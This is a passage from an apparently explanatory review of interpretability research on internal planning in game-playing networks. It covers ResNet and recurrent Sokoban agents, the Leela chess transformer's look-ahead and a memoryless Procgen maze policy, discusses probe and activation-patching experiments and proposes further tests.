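They also drew the box plan at each of the first ten layers for the opening board of four levels. In two levels, the plan at layer 10 would solve the puzzle. In one of these, the plan at layer 1 sends two boxes on the left to the same target. The upper box can reach no other target, and by layer 10 the plan sends the lower box to one farther away. Parts of the plan grow forward from boxes and others backward from targets, as in the DRC. In the other two levels, the plan at layer 10 still fails, though in one the network has dropped an impossible route to the nearest target.

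Finally, they edited the plan in levels with a short route and a long one. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get an effect, as with the DRC(9,1). At the first layer, the edits worked very well for both agent and box routes. At later layers, edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to a box's route, which fits the idea that the network settles the box moves first.

In a later version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues probe their own ResNet. A probe that reads all the layers predicts box moves with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed moves and false alarms) of 84.5 per cent, about the same as for the DRC(3,3). Probes that read one layer at a time improve over the first four of the nine sections and reach at most 63.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The larger probe also has many more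 inputs, so it may compute part of the plan itself. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report no edits to this network's plan, so only Bush and colleagues have tested whether a ResNet's plan affects its moves.

### Does the ResNet plan across its layers?

Bush and colleagues conclude, from evidence they call preliminary, that the ResNet does something like iterative planning, with layers in place of the DRC's ticks.

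The rise in probe scores partly supports them. If the convolutions use 3×3 patches, like those in their DRC, each block carries information two squares in every direction. After four blocks, every position can respond to the whole 8×8 board. The box probes keep improving until about layer 10, so the later gains must come from further processing rather than from seeing more of the board.

Further processing is not necessarily planning, however. The probes are trained to predict what the agent later does, and much of that may follow from learned correlations, such as a tendency to push a box towards the nearest target in a clear line. A deep network could represent these correlations more clearly from layer to layer without considering and rejecting any route. The baseline probes can't rule this out, because even a simple rule about walls and boxes may be too complicated for a linear probe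 of the raw board.

A better test would use only squares where the obvious push and the correct push differ because of a distant wall. If the probe first reads the obvious push and changes to the correct one several layers later, the network is revising its plan in response to where a route leads. The drawings contain two such changes, but four levels are too few to show how often they happen.

The edits are harder to reconcile with planning across layers. They worked especially well at layer 1, where the box plan is much less accurate than around layer 10. If the plan is complete around layer 10, changing it there should have the strongest effect. In the DRC(9,1), by contrast, the edits generally worked best at the layers where the probes read the plan most accurately.

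Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts a plan in its lowest layer and refines it afterwards, which would make the draft easy to influence. But a network that evaluates its plans should be able to repair a bad draft. The researchers' edit makes the network take the longer of two routes, even though 23 blocks remain in which it could return to the shorter one. The DRC does repair its plans once the editing stops. The ResNet's residual connections may prevent such repairs by carrying the edit forward from block to block.

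Another possible explanation is that the probe's vector for "never" partly represents "wall". A position at layer 1 can respond only to squares up to two away, so a probe there has to rely on local features, and a wall is the clearest sign that no one will ever push a box off a square or step onto it. Adding four times this vector to the short route would then make that route look blocked, and the rest of the network would send the agent the other way.

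If this is right, the edit changes the network's representation of the board rather than its plan. It would still be evidence about planning, because later layers would have to respond to a false wall by choosing another route. But it would not show that the plans at layer 10 affect the agent's behaviour. One could test this by taking the "wall" vector from a probe trained to detect walls, adding it at layer 1, and comparing the result with that of the original edit.

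A more direct test would run the network on two boards that differ in one distant wall, which changes the best first push. The experimenter would then copy activations from one run into the other, a few squares and one layer at a time. If the plan spreads across the board layer by layer, copying the squares around the changed wall should switch the first push to the other board's only in early layers. Copying squares along the route should do so in middle layers, and copying the box's square in later ones. If the network chose the push by a rule based on nearby features, it would make the same first push on both boards.

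Current evidence favours the view that the ResNet does some planning within a forward pass, but it is much weaker than the evidence for planning in the DRC. The network represents future moves, and at least two examples suggest that it drops routes that fail. No one has shown that the completed plan causes the moves, or found the mechanism that extends and prunes the plan.

### Depth and the width of the board

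The ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied has 48 sequential convolutions, all at full resolution, on a board eight squares wide. The maze policy has 15, mostly at reduced resolution, for mazes up to 25 cells wide. The table compares how far each network can move information by local steps in one forward pass.

| Network | Convolutions or layer runs in one pass | Path-length budget | Board width | Budget divided by width |
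|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (Bush and colleagues) | 48 | 48 squares | 8 | 6.0 |
| ResNet (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | 27 | At least 27 squares | 8 | 3.4 |
| DRC(3,3), one timestep | 9 | 9 squares | 8 | 1.1 |
| Procgen maze policy | 15 | About 5.5 cells | 25 | 0.2 |

The first row assumes 3×3 patches, and the DRC's row leaves out the two convolutions that encode the picture. Counting the maze policy's coarse grids raises its ratio to 1.1.

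A route on the Sokoban board can be much longer than the board is wide. For example, a corridor that runs along every second row of the 8×8 area takes 34 steps to walk. A search that advanced one square per convolution could cover it in a single pass of the 48-layer network, with 14 convolutions left over. The maze policy has only enough layers to cover about a ninth of the shortest corner-to-corner route in a full-size maze.

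This comparison suggests that planning depends on a network's depth relative to the problem, not on recurrence. Neither the two ResNets nor the maze policy has memory, yet researchers have found plan-like representations only in the ResNets. But the two cases differ in other ways. A wrong push in Sokoban can make a level impossible, while a wrong turn in a maze only wastes time, so training rewards looking ahead more strongly in Sokoban. The Sokoban networks also receive one input position per square, while the maze policy has to extract the layout from a blurred picture. Finally, researchers probed the ResNets for planned moves, which no one seems to have done with the maze policy.

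Even within Sokoban, depth alone does not determine how well a network plays. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that their ResNet does more sequential computation per timestep than the DRC and has more parameters, but plays worse. The DRC needs three timesteps to run 27 layers, but it keeps its results between timesteps and continues computing from them. A network can also score well on easy problems with few layers relative to the width of the map. Guez and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers to cross 32×32 maps with scattered square obstacles, and it reached the goal on 90 per cent of them after ten million timesteps.

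No study so far appears to vary depth relative to board size while keeping everything else the same. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its network applies one small block N times to each observation, with the same weights each time, and starts from zeros at the next timestep. The network is recurrent but has no memory between timesteps, so raising N adds only serial computation.

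Across 31 tasks, performance mostly improved with more repetitions, though in the games with discrete actions the best results often came with five. Ghugare and colleagues also trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones, including a grid game in which the agent carries boxes to targets, much as in Sokoban. The repeated block learned faster than ordinary and deep residual networks in all five comparisons and finished ahead in four, although some of the residual networks had five times as many parameters.

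Ghugare and colleagues also prove that for some problems, a policy with too little computing time can match the best policy on every training task and still fail on infinitely many longer ones. Spatial heuristics in mazes carry the same risk. But the proof measures time on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that works one step at a time, so it can't show whether a wide network could make up for a lack of depth. It also doesn't identify which practical problems have this property.

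Their experiments did not vary board size along with N. A direct test could use a network like the ResNet of Bush and colleagues, but with the same weights in every block so that extra depth adds no parameters. One could train versions with 6, 12, 24 and 48 convolutions on boards 8, 12 and 16 squares wide, keeping the number of boxes fixed and lengthening only the corridors. If the network extends plans by local steps, the box probes should peak at later layers as the corridors grow, and the shallower versions should start to fail at shorter routes. If the peak barely moves and the network still solves the levels, it has probably learned to merge distant parts of the board. If the shallow versions do as well as the deep ones, even where the obvious push is wrong, these levels don't require the extra depth.

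## Do feedforward chess networks look ahead?

The ResNets that play Sokoban pass information one or two squares per block, so they use much of their depth to move it across the board. Transformer chess networks don't have this limitation. Researchers have studied one in detail, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

The full program runs a tree search. It uses the network to suggest moves, plays them out on an internal board and evaluates the resulting positions. To find out whether the network looks ahead by itself, researchers switch the search off, give the network one position and read its probability for each legal move. The network must then find a move in a single pass, as the maze policy does. A bot that played this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

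### How information crosses the board

The version that most studies use has 15 transformer layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is one token, the unit that a word or part of a word forms in a language model, and carries its own list of 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which exchange information between squares, followed by a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. In each head, square i gives every square j a weight A(i, j) and then receives

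new(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · v(j),

where v(j) is a list of numbers that the head reads from square j. The weights for one square add up to 1, and they depend on what the squares contain.

Since attention lets each square draw on any other, a bishop on a1 can affect the activations at h8 within one layer. With 3×3 convolutions, this would take seven layers. But whether the bishop attacks h8 also depends on whether a piece blocks the diagonal. That information has to come from earlier layers or from smolgen, a component that uses the whole board to adjust the attention weights.

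Depth still limits how many moves ahead the network can work, because the opponent's reply depends on the current move and the follow-up depends on the reply. If the network worked through a line of seven half-moves (single turns by one player) in order, it would have about two of its 15 layers for each. Width also limits how many lines it can represent. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 27,000 possible lines of three half-moves, while the activations for the whole board contain 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers after each layer. That is too few to represent the position at the end of every line separately, so any search inside the network would have to be selective.

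Leela's training favors looking ahead more than a maze policy's training does. For each position, the network was trained to predict how often a tree search, guided by an earlier network, had tried each move. It therefore learned to reproduce in one forward pass the results of a search that had used many.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Many good chess moves require no look-ahead, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions where simple rules fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and a known best line for both sides, which had to be at least three half-moves long. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

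- A small convolutional network with 390,000 parameters gives none of the player's moves in the line more than 10 per cent.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50 per cent.
- The small network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50 per cent, so there is one obvious reply and one follow-up to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a mistake unless one considers the rook move.

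### Tracing one future move

Jenner and colleagues tested whether information about the follow-up affects the current move. For each puzzle, they made a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose one that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly changed the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

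The square with the alteration mattered most in early layers, and the square where the current move lands mattered most in the last layers, because Leela computes a move's score from its starting and landing squares. In the middle layers, the square where the follow-up lands (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, replacing its activations lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

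Information about the follow-up must then reach the current move's square. Much of it seems to go through one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). The researchers set one of this head's 4,096 attention weights to zero, the one that carries information from the follow-up's square to the current move's square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

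Other heads follow the rules for moving pieces. Of the 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose weights mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network evaluates the follow-up by its consequences, it might use these heads to work out what the piece would attack from its new square. To test this, they took puzzles with longer lines and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the follow-up's square, except along the follow-up move itself. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

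Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land. For each square y, it combines the activations there with those at the current move's landing square t₁:

P(y) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ]

Here h is a square's list of activations, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The gap makes it unlikely that the probe computes the follow-up itself. But the control does not show whether Leela calculates the follow-up or uses a memorized tactic.

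### Five and seven half-moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh half-moves. The fifth half-move affected the current move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh was weak, since it had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz therefore places the limit of the network's look-ahead around the seventh half-move. The "up to seven moves" in the abstract are half-moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

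The results depended strongly on the type of position. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It mattered less in other types of three-half-move puzzle, and no single head had a strong effect when all three half-moves landed on different squares. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in lines that did not.

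Cruz also found signs that the network reuses the same mechanism at different depths. The fifth half-move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player moved elsewhere, but almost none when the player captured a piece that had just moved. The third half-move also had a larger effect in the first case than in the second. This similarity would be less expected if the network had stored each long combination separately. Still, Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

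Probes could read the opponent's moves, but replacing activations at those moves' landing squares had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in their puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply may not make the player's move any worse. A search has to take the reply into account to judge a line, so this result leaves a gap in the evidence for look-ahead.

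### More than one line

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. The paper shows that Leela represents future moves along one best line. Search would also require comparing that line with others. A network could follow a single promising line, find that it fails and fall back on a safe move without comparing two lines.

Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play. In an interview that Filan published as *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, he described an informal test on a few puzzles where either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Interfering with one of the moves left Leela's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as if the network had computed that either move was enough to win. The team did not run a systematic experiment, because it was hard to find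 many such puzzles automatically.

Cruz found a larger set of 609 puzzles by filtering about four million from Lichess. In each, Leela gave at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. Replacing the activations at the square of one line's follow-up move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line separately. The network can therefore represent two lines of play at once, including one it will not play.

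The dependence of each first move on the square of its own follow-up is more informative than the rise in the other move's odds. The two moves share most of the probability, so weakening one automatically strengthens the other. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the four types of puzzle whose results Cruz shows contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that BT4, a newer Leela network, processes rival first moves largely in parallel. They broke the network's activations into a large set of simpler features, many with a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then selected the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7 per cent, or about 13 shared features.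 The overlap fell to 1.6 per cent when the network clearly preferred one move. Features also influenced others in their own set much more than those in the rival set. Separate features for each first move do not by themselves show that the network looks ahead, though, because a network that scored each move by its appearance could also have them.

One of their positions shows how unreliable this evaluation can be. White's queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gives that move 28.8 per cent and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7 per cent. A program that checked every legal move for mate would find this one by searching one half-move deep.

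The network takes some consequences of its moves into account. Lin and colleagues copied the activation of the "rook defends this square" feature to the square where the queen would give mate. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent, as it should if the rook could capture the queen.

### Calculation or recognition?

A reader of Jenner's post argued that the original experiments could not distinguish look-ahead from recognizing patterns that span several moves. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, a network might learn that the knight move often works when the black king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back and block the mate. Its output would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so damaging the activations on that square would hurt its performance, as it did Leela's.

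On this account, a network relying on a learned pattern would still play the knight move if it had never seen the blocking bishop, while one that calculated the line would notice the block. Jenner replied that the two possibilities lie on a continuum. A network could learn the trick for particular squares, for any rook on the h-file, for any rook mate, or for tactics against the queen as well as the king. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited attention heads that work across many kinds of position as evidence of general machinery.

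The critic then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which don't look like positions from ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, 54,424 followed the normal rules and had solutions that the chess engine Stockfish confirmed. The critic kept the 1,895 with exactly one winning first move. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

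Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. If it did so by calculating the mate, longer mates should have been harder, but it solved them more often than short ones. A player who had seen the mate would also have been confident of winning, but Leela's estimated chance of winning was around 40 per cent for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30 per cent for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero on average, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

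The effect of length is not clear evidence against calculation. As the critic pointed out, a composer of a short mate has few later moves in which to be clever, so the first move tends to be more surprising. Jenner also thought these problems were so hard that Leela often chose the right move because it looked natural, without seeing why it won. His own filter had removed puzzles that a weak network could solve that way, and in the remaining puzzles, replacing activations at the follow-up's square changed Leela's estimate of its winning chances.

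Jenner and the critic disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results also fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and is occasionally helped by look-ahead, but ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success.

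The critic also proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations, which was to train a network to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced mate, but leave one tactic out of the mate-prediction data. A network that calculates could play out the moves it knows and recognize the mate at the end, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect that tactic with mate. Neither had run the experiment, but Jenner expected a network to pass for a narrow tactic and was unsure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank.

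Later work on other chess networks gives mixed evidence. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer and tested it on positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it adapted its strategy to some extent but remained weaker than programs that search explicitly. The network therefore does more than recall stored positions, but either general patterns or calculation could explain how.

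Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes skill level as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the influential attention heads towards later layers for every type of move tested. If the extra skill came from calculating further ahead, longer mates should show a larger shift. The shift, measured against that for the best alternative move, was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.51 layers for a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once. In Maia-3, the type of tactic predicted the use of deeper layers better than the length of the line did. This is only indirect evidence about Leela, which learned from a search program instead of from human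 games.

Ladders in Go offer a way to test how far ahead a network looks. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and nearly every move is forced. The group escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, which can be most of the board away, so the stones near the start don't determine the outcome. An experimenter could lengthen the ladder and record the length at which a network without search begins to fail. The network might still learn a shortcut, such as checking the whole diagonal at once, so the experimenter would also have to examine its internal computation to see whether it follows the chase move by move.

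### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked how the move choice changed across the layers of the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They then played the resulting 16 policies, one for the input and one for each layer, against each other.

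Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 after layer 14, so more than half of the gain came from the last three layers, which include L12H12. The early ratings may understate what the network has computed by then, because information used by later layers may not yet be in a form the output step can read.

In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68 per cent.

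They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles to see whether the mechanism had failed. The follow-up move's square was again unusually important in the middle layers, and the single weight in L12H12 again had a large effect. Probes decoded the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 63 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the feed-forward step after it overturned the choice.

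The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They adjusted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before. The results show that the network had the information it needed, but not exactly how its preference for safe moves works.

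Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose, and it rated the correct move higher in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. If a single pass compared moves by how the network would evaluate the resulting positions, it would rarely make these mistakes. The evaluation does have an advantage in this test, because it starts from a position one half-move later and can use all 15 layers to assess it.

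Leela's training objective is probably not to blame for the forgotten puzzles, because it would have rewarded the correct moves if these positions had come up in training. Leela learned to imitate a search and not to solve puzzles, but when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average.

### Look-ahead, comparison and search

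Comparing several lines of play demands more of a network than looking ahead along one, and actual search demands more still. The table shows which of the four checks for internal search each finding is relevant to.

| Finding | What it covers | Bearing on the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging the follow-up's square, or one attention weight, changes the move (Jenner and colleagues) | One line | Meets the causal check in the selected puzzles |
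| A probe reads the follow-up (Jenner and colleagues) | One line | Shows part of a plan, but only the one the network plays |
| Hiding the follow-up's consequences weakens the current move (Jenner and colleagues) | One line | Supports evaluation by outcome |
| Each of two first moves depends on its own follow-up (Cruz) | Two lines | Meets the check for candidate plans and partly that for evaluation, in about 600 puzzles |
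| The top two moves use mostly separate features (Lin and colleagues) | First moves | Does not meet a check by itself, since a first move is not a plan |
| Late layers discard correct solutions (Sandmann and colleagues) | One line | Shows that a represented line does not always decide the move |

Checking for a represented target is difficult in chess because the aim is a kind of position and not an object on the board. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate, and others that respond when the network rates the position as nearly won or nearly lost. These features represent good outcomes, but no one has shown that the network uses them to score the end of each line. Jenner thinks it unlikely that Leela has a separate, replaceable objective.

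There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line in tactical positions and suggestive evidence that it compares two lines, but no evidence that it runs a general search. Nobody has described a search mechanism in Leela the way Taufeeque and colleagues did for the recurrent Sokoban agent.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5 per cent of their initial set of positions, all of which had a decisive tactic. Jenner reports in his post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though the team did not measure this systematically. He also points out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. He told Filan that the interventions had no effect even in some of the selected puzzles.

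The filters also changed the mix of tactics. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. When the two squares differed, the effects were generally weaker, and the key weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. The average results for this head therefore mostly describe how it behaves in sacrifices.

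Selection also makes the probe look more accurate. The small network must give the reply a fairly high probability, and Leela must choose the correct follow-up once it reaches that position, so the remaining lines are unusually predictable. The probe's 92 per cent accuracy is for these lines and would probably be lower where several continuations are reasonable.

The filters cannot explain the causal results, because Jenner and colleagues did not choose puzzles by whether the follow-up's square was important, and they set their thresholds without looking at the experiments' results. But because they filtered the puzzles, the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead during a normal game. To estimate that, one could take random positions from Leela's own games, find the best line in each with a strong engine, and repeat the interventions without removing the positions that a small network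 solves or that Leela gets wrong.

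## Can acting over many timesteps supply the search that one pass lacks?

The tests on chess networks allow one forward pass on one position. The Procgen mouse gets a new pass at every timestep, up to 500 per episode, so a full episode runs 7,500 sequential convolutions. If the policy could continue a calculation from an earlier timestep, as the recurrent Sokoban agent does, its 15 layers would hardly limit the routes it could trace. Whether it can depends on what information carries over from each pass to the next.

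### What one pass leaves for the next

Let m stand for the walls and the cheese, sₜ for the mouse's cell at timestep t, and aₜ for its action. An episode repeats two steps:

aₜ ~ f(m, sₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = move(m, sₜ, aₜ)

The feedforward network has no memory between timesteps, and the walls and cheese never change, so only the mouse's position can carry information from one timestep to the next. A full-size maze has 337 open cells (169 rooms and 168 openings), so the position can record at most log₂ 337, or about 8.4 bits. Each of the five possible actions moves the mouse one cell or leaves it in place. By comparison, the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained keeps 64 numbers for every square in each of its three layers, or 19,200 in all, and can rewrite them several times per timestep.

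The mouse's position is also poorly suited to storing information, because the mouse has to change it to move through the maze. Suppose the mouse takes the upper exit at a junction and reaches a dead end. Its position there is the only record of the failure, and that record is lost when it walks back. At the junction, the policy receives the same image as before, so it produces the same action probabilities.

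Walking doesn't reveal anything new about the maze either, because the agent sees all of it from the start. Walking does reveal more in RandomMazes, an earlier game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the agent sees only the 9×9 cells around it. The two games use the same maze-building algorithm, range of sizes and limit of 500 timesteps. Agents with LSTM layers, which can remember corridors they have left, eventually came close to optimal play in RandomMazes.

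A person watching the game can see the mouse's position between passes, so opaque serial depth does not accumulate over the 500 passes.

The picture might show slightly more about the mouse than which cell it is in. The documentation for *Procgen Benchmark* does not specify whether the drawn mouse turns to face the way it last moved. If it does turn, the policy can see part of its last action. One could check whether the policy uses this information by mirroring the mouse in otherwise identical pictures and comparing the action probabilities.

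### Why a deterministic mouse cannot recover from a wrong turn

A deterministic policy always takes its most probable action. Assuming the picture shows only the mouse's position, each cell in a given maze always leads to the same next cell, so a mouse that returns to a cell repeats the same loop forever.

In a maze without loops, this rules out detours. A mouse that walks to the tip of a dead branch and turns round comes back to the cell next to the tip, where it always steps towards the tip. It goes back and forth between those two cells until time runs out. A deterministic policy without memory therefore reaches the cheese by the direct route or not at all, so extra timesteps cannot make up for anything a single pass gets wrong.

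Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, produced the same failure in a simpler task. An agent guesses the label of a clothing picture. If it is wrong, it loses one point and guesses again on the same picture. An agent trained with DQN, a standard method that learns a value for each action, either labeled a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every timestep. Two variants performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

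Training had given the agent no reason to prepare for mistakes. When the observation contains the full state, some deterministic policy without memory is always optimal, and standard methods look for that policy. But after limited training, the agent cannot be sure what a new observation means. Ghosh and colleagues prove that acting well under this uncertainty is equivalent to acting well in a task where part of the state is hidden. In such tasks, memory or randomness can help. Their method, which trains an ensemble of policies, improved scores on unseen levels of several Procgen games.

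Their argument concerns too little data, but a policy with too few layers to trace a route is in a similar position. The picture determines the correct exit, but the policy cannot work it out. The best remedy would be to try the exits in order of confidence, but the mouse has no record of the exits it has already tried, so it can only act at random.

### One more bit

With one more bit of memory, the mouse could keep its right hand on the wall and be certain to find the cheese given enough time, whereas now it can get stuck forever. Counted in cells instead of rooms, the full circuit takes 672 moves, because it crosses each of the 336 links between cells once in each direction. Position and heading together make 672 combinations, or 9.4 bits, and the mouse's position already supplies 8.4 of those.

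Time would usually be less of a problem than it looks. When the cheese is in a dead end, the right-hand and left-hand rules take a total of 672 moves to reach it, an average of 336, which is well under the limit of 500. If the game drew the mouse facing the direction of its last move, a network without memory could follow a wall using only the cells next to the mouse. If the drawing only flipped between left and right, it would not show which way the mouse was heading in vertical corridors.

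### How far random choices go

In practice, the agent samples its actions, so it eventually leaves any loop. How long that takes depends on how much each pass contributes.

Suppose first that it contributes nothing, and the mouse steps to a random open neighbour every time. In the long run, such a walk crosses each link equally often in each direction. A maze with 336 links has 672 directed crossings, so the walk crosses a particular link in a particular direction once every 672 steps on average. Between two such crossings it makes exactly one round trip over that link. The round trips over the separate links of a route add up, so the average time to go from one end to the other and back is

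2 × (links in the maze) × (length of the route).

For the shortest possible corner-to-corner route, this gives a round trip of 2 × 336 × 48 = 32,256 steps. The maze generator treats the two corners alike, so the outward trip takes half of that on average, or 16,128 steps, which is more than 30 times the limit. If the mouse chose each of its five actions with equal probability, and so often stood still or walked into walls, the round trip would take 80,880 steps.

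Wandering takes fewer steps in some mazes than in the average one. In the best case, the route has no side branches and the rest of the maze lies beyond the cheese. The mouse then needs 48², or 2,304, steps on average, and its chance of arriving within 500 is about 6 per cent. Searching over the last five cells would not be enough, because wandering to within five cells of the cheese still takes 1,849 steps on average. A policy that regularly solves large mazes must therefore get information about the route from its individual passes.

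A policy that acts over many timesteps may need little search. In a bare corridor of 48 moves, a mouse that steps the right way 55 per cent of the time arrives after about 430 steps. A mouse can therefore succeed often even if its individual choices are very unreliable, as long as it is more likely to step the right way than the wrong way almost everywhere.

Dead branches are harder because a memoryless mouse can't switch from exploring one to leaving it. Its move probabilities at each cell are the same on the way in as on the way out. If it favors moving inward, it gets trapped near the tip, and if it favors moving outward, it turns back soon after entering. The table gives the average number of steps from the tip back to the junction for a mouse that always moves, in a branch with no side branches.

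| Length of the branch | Steps outward 60% of the time | No preference | Steps inward 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 15 | 25 | 54 |
| 10 cells | 38 | 100 | 630 |
| 20 cells | 88 | 400 | About 39,800 |

The last column describes a mouse that is drawn straight towards the cheese and into a dead end pointing that way. Random actions get it out of a five-cell dead end quickly, but out of a ten-cell one too late. The same numbers apply to a stretch of the correct route that leads away from the cheese, because the mouse's tendency to move towards the cheese keeps turning it back.

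A preference for leaving branches also makes the mouse likely to miss cheese at the tip on any one visit. If the preference is 60 per cent, a mouse that has just entered a ten-cell branch has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the tip before it is back at the junction. The mouse therefore cannot have the same preference in every branch and has to use the picture to choose which ones to explore.

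Acting over many timesteps can therefore correct mistakes that span a few cells. Over longer stretches, each pass has to favor the right direction at cells where the nearby layout suggests the wrong one, which requires the calculation that was supposed to be too long for one pass.

### What the recorded episodes show

No published study appears to have counted how often the maze policy turns back or moves back and forth. Mini and colleagues recorded which destination the mouse reached, and in certain mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. The mouse may have been caught in a trap in those mazes, but they don't describe what it did. Their path probability covers only the direct route, so a mouse that arrives after three detours can score the same as one that never arrives.

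The closest measurement comes from Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues found that their feedforward ResNet almost never walks in cycles, and that walking in cycles could only trap or delay it. Their recurrent agent does walk in cycles, and its hidden state keeps changing as it walks. After 98.8 per cent of cycles, it did not begin another for at least as many steps as the cycle had taken.

We can't infer what the maze policy does from the ResNet's record, because the maze has no penalty per step and so training on it does less to discourage wandering.

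To measure how much wandering contributes, one could run the policy twice on the same mazes, once sampling actions and once always taking the most probable action. A deterministic mouse can't recover from a mistake, so its success rate at each route length is the share of routes on which every pass chose correctly. Any additional success with sampling comes from acting repeatedly. If the success of both versions fell at the same route length, wandering would add little. Like the test by route length, this comparison works best with a policy trained on cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

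### A mouse that leaves a trail

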